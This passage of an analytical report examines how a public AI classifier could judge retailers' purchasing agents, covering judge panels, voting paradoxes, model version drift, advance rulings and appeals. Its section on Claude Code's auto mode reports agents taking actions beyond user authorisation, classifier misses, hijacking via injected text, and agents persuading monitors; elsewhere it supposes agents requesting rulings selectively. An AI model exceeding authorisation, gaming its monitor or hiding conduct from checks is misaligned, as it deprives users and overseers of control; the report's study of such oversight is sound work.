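Running several models does not protect against a dishonest operator who controls all of them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated a society of agents from three organisations. When a central host ran enforcement for all of them and cheated, one agent committed 71 crimes over five runs. Other agents filed 42 complaints, and the system upheld none of them, while the honest organisations' agents received 55 sanctions for things they had not done. When the organisations ran enforcement jointly and one of them cheated, its false reports failed because an honest organisation checked them and found no record of a crime. An operator who runs three models on its own server is in a similar position to the central host. Removing that single point of failure would require separate organisations to run the models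 and each publish its own result.

### Splits and ties

Unlike a single model, a panel needs a rule for combining several answers into one. That rule can matter more than the choice of members. Zhang and colleagues had three judges check whether responses from the five OpenAI models they tested broke the rules. Among the requests that divided those models most, all five gave a response flagged as a violation or possible violation in 9.7% of cases when a majority of judges had to flag it, and in 49.4% when one judge was enough.

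Suppose that three models each catch 80% of forbidden acts and wrongly flag 10% of permitted ones, that their errors are independent, and that 20% of submitted cases involve forbidden acts.

| Operator publishes "forbidden" if | Forbidden acts caught | Permitted acts flagged | Share of "forbidden" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only model says so | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Any of three models says so | 99.2% | 27.1% | 48% |
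| At least two of three say so | 89.6% | 2.8% | 89% |
| All three say so | 51.2% | 0.1% | 99% |

If the models' errors were correlated, the results in the last three rows would be closer to those in the first. The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrongful boycott could ruin a small company, the association might require unanimity and accept that it will miss half of the violations.

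An odd number of judges prevents ties only when there are two possible answers. With three possible answers, a panel of three judges can split evenly between "permitted", "forbidden" and "unclear". Kohli's nine judges tied on about 1% of questions in the main test, and Kohli broke the ties with an effectively random but reproducible calculation. That is adequate for a benchmark, but a company that lost customers because of such a tie-break would have a fair complaint, so a tied panel should return "unclear".

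The operator must also decide what the models vote on. The rule against political pressure has two clauses that a model must judge, and it forbids conduct only if both are met. The models' votes could divide as follows.

| | The message urged a political decision | The message influenced the agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
| Model B | Yes | No | Permitted |
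| Model C | No | Yes | Permitted |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Permitted |

If the operator counts verdicts, the retailer wins two to one. If it counts votes on each clause and then applies the rule, the retailer loses, even though only one model considered its conduct forbidden. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, and no voting rule eliminates it. Counting by clause gives enforcers a reason they can check against the published rule, while counting verdicts never forbids what most of the panel would permit. The operator has to announce its method before seeing the votes, because otherwise it could choose the method that produces the winner it wants.

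### A procedure for the association

The association should first test each model alone on cases that people have labelled, and record the best one for each rule. It can then form a panel and compare it with that model on fresh cases. Only the cases on which the two differ help show which is more accurate. Suppose the panel gets 455 of 500 cases right and the best model gets 450, and they differ on 25 cases, with the panel right on 15 and the model on 10. If the two were equally accurate, the panel would do at least this well on those 25 cases about one time in five, so the result would not justify choosing a panel for its accuracy.

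The operator should also calculate φ and β from the same labels. If φ is high, the operator can replace a panel member with a slightly weaker model that makes mistakes on different cases. If β is high for one rule, every candidate is failing on the same cases, and the operator should rewrite the rule or send those cases to people.

A panel can be worthwhile even if it is no more accurate than a single model. If a misleading account has a 10% chance of fooling each model, and the models fail independently, it will fool at least two of three only 2.8% of the time. The protection shrinks if the models share a weakness, so the operator should test the same misleading accounts on all of them. A panel also limits the effect of a model favouring its own family. If one of three judges comes from the same family as the retailer's agent, the other two can outvote it.

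The extra computing adds little cost. At the earlier estimate of four cents for 20 runs, three models would cost 12 cents per case. The larger drawbacks are that three models have to be tested instead of one, and that verdicts are harder to predict, because a retailer planning its conduct has to anticipate three readings of a rule and how they will combine.

If the best model does as well as the panel and manipulation is not a serious threat, the association can let that model give the verdict and use a second model, from another family, to check it. The operator publishes "permitted" or "forbidden" only if the two agree, and otherwise publishes "unclear". In Zhang and colleagues' test, pairs of models disagreed on 23% to 32% of responses, so the association can expect roughly a quarter of hard cases to remain unresolved. The share should be much lower for routine cases.

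If members have strong reasons to influence verdicts, three models run by separate organisations are safer than one. Each model would judge the frozen file under the 20-run protocol, and its result would count as one vote. The operator would publish the three votes with the combined verdict and state that only the combined verdict is official. Otherwise the retailer could advertise the one vote that cleared it.

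The vote also shows where more checking could change the result. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that measures of average independence overlook this, because another check helps only where a single vote can decide the outcome. A human reviewer who counts as one more judge can turn a two-to-one vote into a tie but can't change the outcome of a unanimous one. People should still review a random sample of unanimous verdicts, because errors shared by all the judges would otherwise go unnoticed.

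If the models disagree because the retailer's file lacks the agent's logs, adding another model won't help, since it wouldn't have the logs either.

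## Keeping verdicts stable when models are replaced

Suppose the classifier returns "forbidden" in March and the retailer's partners stop trading with it. In September somebody submits the same frozen file and gets "permitted", although the association has not changed the rule. Random variation between runs could explain this, but so could a change to the model or its instructions. The provider may have updated the model without renaming it, or retired it. The operator may have moved to a new version, or somebody may have altered the instructions given before the case. A boycott takes time to work, so a verdict that lasts only as long as a model version may not be worth acting on.

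### How far verdicts move

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and counted a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 as an acceptance. In one sample, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 82% of papers, and Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 12%. The share accepted fell by 52 percentage points between these versions on 183 randomly drawn papers, and by 53 points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60 papers. Running the same version twice changed the verdict on at most five papers. OpenAI's models changed less, since none ever accepted more than 29%.

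The two Opus versions ranked 57 papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Stating in the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help, as Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%.

Some of the added strictness may reflect greater ability. Once rewritten to remove evaluative wording, Opus 5.5's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6's. Another model checked the reviews of 30 papers against the papers' text and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. A newer classifier might also detect an entry in the retailer's logs that its predecessor missed, in which case the changed verdict would be a correction. Peer review also has a much vaguer standard than a rule with published definitions, so verdicts under such a rule would probably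 change less.

A newer version of a model may judge more leniently than the one it replaces. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as judges of research proposals. Qwen became more lenient. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though its written reasons were still specific to each proposal.

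Changing the surrounding instructions can also change a model's verdicts. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge's labels changed within a day, probably because the program that sent the requests had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens before the prompt. Guo replaced the standard system prompt with a single line, which lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate from 82% to 57% but changed none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings.

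Outsiders can detect unannounced changes only by repeating the same requests. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% in three months. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more text about Israel, without any announcement. If a classifier started refusing to classify letters from politicians, enforcers would have no verdict on them.

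### The Perspective API

The closest precedent for a public classifier is the Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. It scores a comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. They argue that it held its position partly because others were already using it. Hadfield explains the authority of a classification institution the same way.

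Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on a public set of about 100,000 prompts. The original scores, from 2020 or earlier, classed 21,744 prompts as toxic, but the API classed only 11,676 as toxic in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the same outputs from 37 language models in a public ranking, which moved one OpenAI model up from 35th place to 23rd.

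Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain its classifier. Slurs and coded language change over time, and an early version had scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. The newer scores may well have been more accurate. But without version numbers, researchers who compared results from different years could not tell whether a difference came from the texts or from the classifier. If a public classifier changed in this way, some companies would still be under boycott for conduct that it now permits.

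The service closes on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company will offer no direct help with migration and stopped taking new requests for access in February. Nobody will then be able to check an old score by scoring the text again. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts and asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the guidelines its annotators followed. The API also has no obvious replacement. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested possible alternatives on slurs that members of the targeted group use themselves, and found low agreement with human judgement across the models.

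### Notice periods and pinned versions

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. The minimum is three months for specialised variants, and previews may get as little as two weeks. GPT-4.1 nevertheless got three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and a customer complained on OpenAI's forum that OpenAI had not given the required notice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days, down from an earlier general minimum of six months, so the notice terms can change too. Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again, but for now requests to them fail.

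In October 2026 Google began to answer requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, with Gemini 3.8 Flash. From 15 December it will answer requests for Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. In Guo's main sample of 24 papers, Argon accepted 33% and Carbon 8%, so an operator who changed nothing could therefore get a much harsher judge under the old name. A year earlier, Google's *Gemini deprecations* described a model that had been shut down as "completely turned off". Requests for such a model would presumably fail, which would at least alert the operator.

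Pinning a version means requesting one dated release, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", instead of a general name like "gemini-flash-latest", which Google pointed at a different model in January 2026 and again in May. Pinning works only until the provider retires that release, and its replacement may not support the same settings. Recent Claude models, for example, return an error if the operator sets the temperature to zero.

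### A replacement test

Before switching, the association can test the new model on settled cases, meaning those whose published verdicts nobody still disputes. Suppose it has 50,000 of them and draws 500 at random. The operator runs each frozen file through the new model under the 20-run protocol, which would cost about $20 at the earlier estimate of four cents per case. Suppose ten verdicts change, or 2%. The 95% interval is about 1.1% to 3.6%, so rerunning all 50,000 cases would change roughly 550 to 1,800 verdicts.

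The operator should also rerun the old model on the same 500 cases while it still can. If four of the old model's verdicts change, random variation could account for much of the difference between the models. If nine of the ten verdicts that changed with the new model went from "permitted" to "forbidden", the new model is probably stricter, because a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. People who don't know which model gave which verdict should then judge the ten cases. If they side with the new model in six and the old one in four, the operator has little reason to think the new model is more accurate.

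Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy, and estimate that an audit of about 200 model calls can tell them apart. The operator can apply their scheme by counting the runs that return "forbidden", which gives a score from 0 to 20.

| What has changed | Sign in the settled cases | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Scores shift in one direction and the cases keep their order | Adjust the cut-off |
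| Order | Cases change places more than they do when one version is rerun | Judge the cases again |
| Ability to discriminate | Almost every case gets the same score | Do not use the new model |

Adjusting the cut-off is easy, but it can't restore the original order of cases that the new model ranks differently. In Zhang and Yang's data, a single overall adjustment accounted for less than 8% of the variation across proposals.

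The operator also needs a smaller weekly check, in case the provider changes the model without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends a fixed set of items and human labels. If "forbidden" verdicts become more common among new cases but not in the fixed set, the cases have changed, not the judge.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of five version changes, the largest of which moved scores by 133 points out of 1,000. Detecting changes in verdicts takes more cases because a verdict carries less information than a score. If an update changes 2% of verdicts, a set of 20 cases has only a 33% chance of including at least one changed verdict, and a 95% chance requires about 150 cases.

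### Old verdicts and new readings

The surest way to keep verdicts stable is to freeze an open-weight model. If the operator stores a copy with the prompt and the software, no provider can retrain or withdraw it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear versioning for new projects, but warn that people version their prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw versioned its model.

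Freezing a model also preserves its mistakes and gives dishonest parties more time to find wordings that fool it. In Zhang and Yang's test, two of the three new versions were much better than their predecessors at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, while the third was much worse. Neither always upgrading nor never upgrading would have given an association the better version each time.

A database of binding verdicts removes much of this conflict. Each published verdict stands for its own case, so the association can use the better model for new cases without reversing any of the 50,000 existing verdicts. But two retailers that did the same thing a month apart could get opposite verdicts. The operator can make this less likely by adding the most similar past cases to the prompt, although any mistakes in them would then spread to new verdicts. A verdict known to be wrong should not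 stay binding forever, because a company may be losing customers over it. The association could reopen a verdict when people find it wrong, but not merely because a newer model returns a different one.

Announcing a new model's start date gives retailers time to adjust. An operator that waits for a retirement notice may have only 60 days to test the new model and announce the change, but versions usually overlap. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and will not retire Opus 4.6 before February 2027. An operator using Opus 4.6 could have announced in October that Opus 5.5 would take over in January, and published the test results, including every changed verdict.

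A new reading should apply only to conduct that takes place on or after its start date, so that nobody is punished under a reading that did not yet exist. Suppose the retailer's agent dropped the supplier in March, when the classifier treated only threats as "political pressure", and a new model that takes over in July also counts simple requests. If a partner submits the case in August, the March reading should apply, but the provider may have retired the March model by then.

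The association can solve this by adding a dated definition of "political pressure" to the rules. Any later model can then apply the definition that was in force when the conduct occurred. The association's members decide whether requests count as political pressure, instead of finding out after an upgrade. This works only for differences about what a rule means. If the two models give different answers about whether the official's letter influenced the agent, the difference is about a fact, and it is much less unfair to use the better model on old conduct.

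Delaying a replacement can also lead to more wrong verdicts. If the old model is wrong in 6% of new cases and its replacement in 4%, an association that receives 10,000 cases a year accepts 200 more wrong verdicts for each year it waits. It might keep each version for one year and replace it sooner only if it finds a serious fault. That would be possible with current Claude models, whose earliest retirement dates are at least a year after release, but not with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google replaced after eight weeks.

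## Letting agents ask before they act

The retailer's agent could submit its plan to the classifier before dropping the supplier, and change the plan if the answer is "forbidden". This would be an advance ruling, which is an answer that someone gets before acting and may rely on to some stated degree. Governments already issue advance rulings, but few people can afford them. The accounting firm RSM lists the standard 2026 fee for a ruling from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as $43,700. A model that runs a case 20 times in parallel could answer within seconds, for about four cents by the earlier estimate, so a purchasing agent could ask about every doubtful supplier.

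### One query in the retailer's case

Suppose that the official's letter arrives on 3 March, when the supplier already has a poor delivery record. The agent sends the classifier its plan, the letter and the delivery records, and the operator returns this document:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned act | Stop ordering from the supplier on 10 March |
| Facts stated | The full letter; four of the last ten deliveries were late; no court or regulator has found a labour violation |
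| Rule | The rule against political pressure, version 4 |
| Verdict | Permitted (19 of 20 runs) |
| Reasons | The retailer's delivery standard, published before the letter arrived, allows two late deliveries in ten |
| Condition | The retailer applies the same standard to its other suppliers |
| Expiry | 9 June, or when version 5 takes effect |
| Signature | The operator's digital signature |

If the agent had sent only the letter, the verdict should have been "forbidden", and the agent would have learned this while it could still keep the supplier.

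Asking first also makes the hardest clause of the rule easier to apply. If the agent acts without asking, somebody has to work out afterward whether the letter influenced it. A prior ruling can set a condition that a program can check later, such as that other suppliers with the same delivery record are treated equally. The letter might still have prompted the agent to look at this supplier's record, but the retailer could not single the supplier out.

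The operator computes the signature from the document's text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the operator issued exactly this text, and changing even one word makes the check fail. A trading partner that hears about the dropped supplier can therefore confirm that the ruling is authentic without submitting the case again, although the signature does not prove that the deliveries were late.

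### Who may rely on a ruling

An IRS letter ruling applies tax law to the facts one taxpayer describes. Under the rules in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026), that taxpayer may ordinarily rely on the ruling, but a competitor planning the same transaction may not. In an audit, officials check whether the taxpayer described the facts accurately and carried out the transaction substantially as proposed, and whether the law has changed. If the ruling was a mistake, the IRS generally withdraws it only for the future, as long as the taxpayer asked before acting and relied on it in good faith. In May, for example, the IRS revoked a 2019 ruling without retroactive effect, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Revoking Investment Tax Credit Ruling on Accounting Method Changes* (2026).

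The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has a looser system. In a no-action letter, its staff state that they would not recommend enforcement against whoever asked, on the facts described. According to the SEC's *No Action Letters*, the staff sometimes let others in substantially similar circumstances rely on a letter, and they reserve the right to change their position. The SEC (1980) stressed that the letters express the views of its staff, not the Commission's official views.

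Informal advice gives the least protection. An IRS employee's explanation over the phone does not bind the IRS, and neither does a letter that describes the law in general terms.

The IRS can honour its own rulings because it collects the tax. The operator of a public classifier punishes nobody, so its ruling protects the retailer only if the trading partners agree to respect it, which the association could make a condition of membership. The SEC's staff sometimes let one party rely on another's ruling, but the association has less need to allow this because a new query costs so little. Requiring each retailer to ask for itself also avoids arguments about whether two cases are similar enough.

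### Simple answers to complicated rules

In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) studied the automated tools that US federal agencies use to explain the law to the public. One of them, the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, received more than five million visits in 2020. In one of their examples, a car salesman wants to know whether he can deduct the cost of a business degree from his taxable income. After a short, fixed series of yes-or-no questions, the tool tells him that he can. But the IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others. If the IRS audits the salesman, the tool's answer does not bind the agency, and he would struggle to use it as a defence against penalties.

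An answer can also be correct but too narrow. A permanent resident asks Emma, the US immigration agency's chatbot, about leaving the country for eight months to care for a relative. Emma replies that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status. But an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship. A lawyer would probably have asked the resident whether she planned to apply for it.

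In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word to mean presenting complicated law as simple without changing the law itself. The retailer's ruling includes reasons and conditions because "permitted" alone could hide a disputed reading of the rule.

In *Exceptional Cases*, Cauble (2025) shows that the format of official guidance can change what people conclude from it. Survey respondents judged whether a taxpayer who leaves a smoky city on a doctor's advice can count the travel as a medical expense. Of those who read an IRS publication, 77% concluded that the travel did not count, compared with 53% of those who went through an official online tool's questions. The law is uncertain, so neither group was clearly right. But people who answer "no" to one of the tool's questions don't see a later question about trips for general health, a subject the publication covers openly.

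Cauble points out that a user of the tool can disclose only the facts its questions cover, whereas an applicant for a letter ruling must disclose everything relevant. A language model can read a full account and may identify an unusual fact that no form covers. But the operator cannot predict the model's answers, and this risk has kept federal agencies from using generative AI for such guidance.

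New York City took the risk in 2023 with a chatbot for business owners. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts how reporters found it giving illegal advice. According to the chatbot, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that the mayor admitted the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but left it online. The city later warned users not to treat its answers as legal advice, and a new mayor's administration had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026.

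A classifier that applies one short published rule has an easier task than a chatbot that covers a whole city's regulations, and it can return "unclear". But if its publisher warned people not to rely on its answers, as the city did, that would defeat the purpose of a public classifier, because trading partners would have no reason to respect those answers.

### When the answer was wrong

Blank and Osofsky would bind an agency to statements its tools show to everyone in the same words, but not to answers that depend on what a user entered, because those answers rely on the user's information being accurate and people could manipulate them. A user who reasonably relied on such an answer could still cite it as a defence against penalties. Cauble sees no fully satisfactory solution. Honouring an overly generous answer gives some taxpayers more than the law allows, but refusing to honour it can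 hurt people who relied on it honestly.

In the retailer's case, honouring a wrong answer would hurt the supplier, which would lose a customer over a query in which it had no say. The association could therefore protect the retailer from a boycott for what its agent did before the operator withdrew the ruling, but not for continuing afterwards. The retailer would then have to consider the supplier again on the same terms as any other supplier.

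This protection should not cover a retailer that left out important facts. The IRS withdraws a letter ruling retroactively if the taxpayer misstated or omitted controlling facts. Cauble notes that this applies even if the omission was innocent, which avoids a difficult inquiry into motive. For some requests about employee benefit plans, the IRS also generally keeps the fee if it later discovers an omission that would have led it to decline to rule. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Annual Procedural Updates* (2025) describes this 2026 change.

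With a model, the operator can fairly easily test whether an omitted fact was controlling by adding it to the file and rerunning the case with the original model and rule version. If the agent failed to mention that the retailer had kept three suppliers with worse delivery records, the verdict would probably change and the ruling would be void from the start, but leaving out the supplier's address would not affect the ruling.

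When a ruling is wrong even though the facts were complete, someone has to bear the loss. Suppose one in 200 "permitted" rulings is wrong and each wrong one costs a supplier $4,000 on average. A fee of $20 per ruling would cover full compensation, but that is 500 times the cost of the computing. The association could offer free advisory answers for small purchases and charge for protected rulings on larger ones. If the operator had to pay the compensation itself, it would have a reason to test the model carefully. But it would also have a reason to answer "forbidden" or "unclear" too often, unless it also had to compensate retailers it wrongly stopped.

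Trading partners need to see a ruling, but a supplier that learns of the retailer's plan too early might stop delivering. Under the SEC's rule in eCFR's *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*, the SEC publishes requests and replies, but the asker can request up to 120 days of confidentiality. The association could similarly wait to publish each ruling until the agent acts on it or 120 days pass, whichever comes first.

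Publishing advice may make it slower and more cautious. *SEC No-Action Letters Under Section 4 of the Securities Act of 1933*, from ACUS, the US agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, includes a separate statement objecting to a requirement to publish facts and reasons that would serve as precedent. The statement warned that staff would no longer dare to give quick, informal advice. A model can write reasons in seconds, but advice would still be slow if people had to approve every published ruling as a precedent.

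### Permission checks in agent products

Some products already use a model to check an agent's actions before they happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier replaces most requests for the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. Riskier actions, such as running commands, go through a fast yes-or-no filter, which Anthropic set to err toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it before deciding. The agent receives a reason with each refusal so it can look for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to a person.

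| Anthropic's test | Fast filter alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, in a sample of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed actions among 52 real ones that exceeded the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed actions among 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history.

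Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later comparison in which 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous request among routine ones. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous requests, while auto mode stopped 89%. The testers may have cared less than usual because they were not working on their own projects. In a separate test with invented attacks, auto mode missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward. Anthropic also commissioned a test of attempts to hijack agents through text they read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with the similar Auto-review mode in OpenAI's Codex.

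Results can be far worse when the user's instructions are vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test built around such instructions, in which auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the user's authorisation. The article's figures imply that the classifier missed 64 of the 115, and that the other 51 never reached it because auto mode allows some kinds of action unchecked. An operator of a public classifier should therefore also measure how many forbidden acts agents take without submitting them to it.

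Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also found that the classifier was less accurate when given both the explanations and the results of earlier actions. A public classifier could similarly use the official's letter and the delivery records, but not the agent's argument for dropping the supplier.

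A permission check uses a similar technique to a public ruling, but like any private filter it serves its user, who can change many of its rules. If the retailer's manager told the agent to do what the official asked, a permission check might well approve the act because the manager had authorised it, even though the association's rule would still forbid it. Nobody outside the retailer would see the approval or have any reason to respect it. A company could set its permission check to require a public ruling before certain acts.

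### Handing over judgement and asking selectively

One objection to advance rulings is that agents, and the people responsible for them, will stop thinking about whether an act is right. Anthropic's figures suggest that people already do this when software asks them too often. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's individual permission requests, and testers in an experiment stopped about 17% of dangerous requests early in a session but only about 5% after 50 prompts. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention when asked about a whole plan.

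People can rely on official guidance and still use other judgement. In Cauble's survey of 143 professional tax preparers, 82% typically used IRS publications together with other sources, and only 4% used them alone. An agent likewise needs instructions to consider more than the classifier's answer, because "permitted" means only that one rule does not forbid the act. Dropping the supplier could still breach a contract or be bad business.

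Agents might also ask only when they expect a yes. This is harmless if an agent that expects a no abandons its plan, but it is a problem if the agent acts without asking. Suppose a retailer drops 40 suppliers soon after officials complain about them, but requests rulings only on the ten cases most likely to be permitted. It could then advertise ten "permitted" verdicts and no "forbidden" ones.

The SEC's rules leave some room for selective asking, because an asker that is refused confidentiality can withdraw its request before the staff reply. But the SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters* rules out questions about unnamed companies and hypothetical situations, which also makes it harder to probe for the boundary of permitted conduct. The association could keep a record of withdrawn queries and require a ruling whenever an agent plans to drop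 a supplier within 90 days of an official's message about that supplier. If a program finds such a case without a ruling in the retailer's records, the trading partners can submit it themselves.

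## Appeals and human review

An appeal has to add something the first decision lacked. If the retailer disputes a "forbidden" verdict, asking the model again would settle little, because it may repeat its mistake or accept an unsound objection.

### What an appeal adds

The simplest appeal adds new evidence, such as a log entry, and the operator can handle it by rerunning the case without involving a person. But if the parties disagree about what the evidence shows or what the rule means, a person who had no part in the original verdict should decide, because a second model often makes the same mistakes as the first. Who appoints that person is a question about control of the classifier.

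The reviewer also has to give reasons that answer the losing party's main argument. Eder, Russo and their co-authors argue in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that good reasons help a losing party decide whether going to court is worthwhile, and help the organisation that made the mistake to find its cause.

Finally, an appeal must be able to correct more than one case. If the model misread a clause, the operator should add the reviewer's decision to the classifier's examples and rerun earlier cases that depended on that clause, because many affected companies will not have appealed. If the model read the clause correctly but the result is unjust, the reviewer should refer the rule to the association's members, who can add a dated exception. If the reviewer ignored the rule instead, this retailer would benefit, but the next one could not predict its verdict.

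The supplier needs a right of appeal too. If only the accused could appeal, reviewers would never correct wrongful verdicts of "permitted".

### Two levels of appeal in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act has created the largest working example of appeals with human review. Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions free of charge, and forbids them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body. Both articles apply whether the platform removed a user's post or left up a post the user reported.

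Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent dispute bodies handle far fewer cases but side with users more often. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, its busiest year so far. It overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre initially accepted about 19,600 of the disputes as eligible and that the 74% is based on nearly 5,000 decisions.

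These rates can be high even when a platform gets most decisions right, because wronged users are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. If half of the wronged users and 2% of the others appeal, 25 appeals will be justified and 19 unjustified. A perfect reviewer would overturn 57% of the appealed decisions, although the platform was right 95% of the time. An operator therefore needs a random sample of labelled cases, rather than appeals, to measure its classifier's accuracy.

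Appeals are better at showing where errors cluster. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with 70% of them (*Transparency Report*, 2026). If a public classifier's errors clustered in a similar way under one rule, that rule would need to be clearer or be applied by a different model.

The same report shows how much an appeal depends on access to evidence:

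| Outcome, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the content and overturned the decision | 1,714 | 17% |
| Overturned by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre may decide for the user by default if the platform does not send the content within 30 days. Users won 88% of the decisions, but most of these were default wins in which the centre did not judge who was right. Many users whose accounts had been suspended told the centre that the process fell short of their expectations. In the later period, the centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

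The retailer holds the agent's logs in its own case. The association could likewise presume against a retailer that withholds its logs, but it would seldom need to if members deposited them in advance.

### Decisions that nobody has to follow

The independent bodies' decisions do not bind the platforms. Eder and colleagues report results from User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin where two of them work. On TikTok, almost 90% of disputed content ended up as User Rights had recommended, but on Meta's platforms only about 13% did. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform's original decision. Appeals Centre Europe complains that it often can't tell whether platforms have acted on its decisions.

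*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) explains that lawmakers made the dispute bodies' decisions non-binding because they feared binding ones would privatise the courts. The paper mainly criticises the fees. The system's design grew out of a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which an outside dispute process made platforms' decisions more accurate. In that experiment, the process was binding and the complainant paid a noticeable fee, which the platform reimbursed only if the complaint succeeded. The final law allows a nominal fee, but users choose among eleven bodies, and competition has driven the fee to zero. The platform pays whether it wins or loses, so a hopeless complaint costs the user nothing. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei work with platforms on this issue, and platforms would save money if fewer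 people complained, but the paper is right that the experiment did not test the system now in use.

A refundable fee charged by the retailers' association would affect large and small companies differently. A retailer that would lose $100,000 from a boycott should appeal even with a 1% chance of success, unless the fee is above about $1,000. A small supplier with a good case might be unable to risk that much. The association could instead scale the fee to the size of the company or the amount in dispute.

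The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study that the European Commission published in November, concludes that the system works, but that how well it works depends partly on whether platforms and settlement bodies cooperate in good faith. The Commission is now gathering evidence for a review of the whole law (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

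A platform can carry out an appeal decision by restoring a post itself, but the operator of a public classifier needs all the trading partners to resume business before a boycott is undone. The operator should therefore publish the appeal decision under the original case number, in place of the first verdict, so that the partners find only one official answer.

### A machine's draft and a human arbitrator

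Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an outsider's decision. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* uses a model in this process for two-party construction disputes that require only documents. Both parties must opt in.

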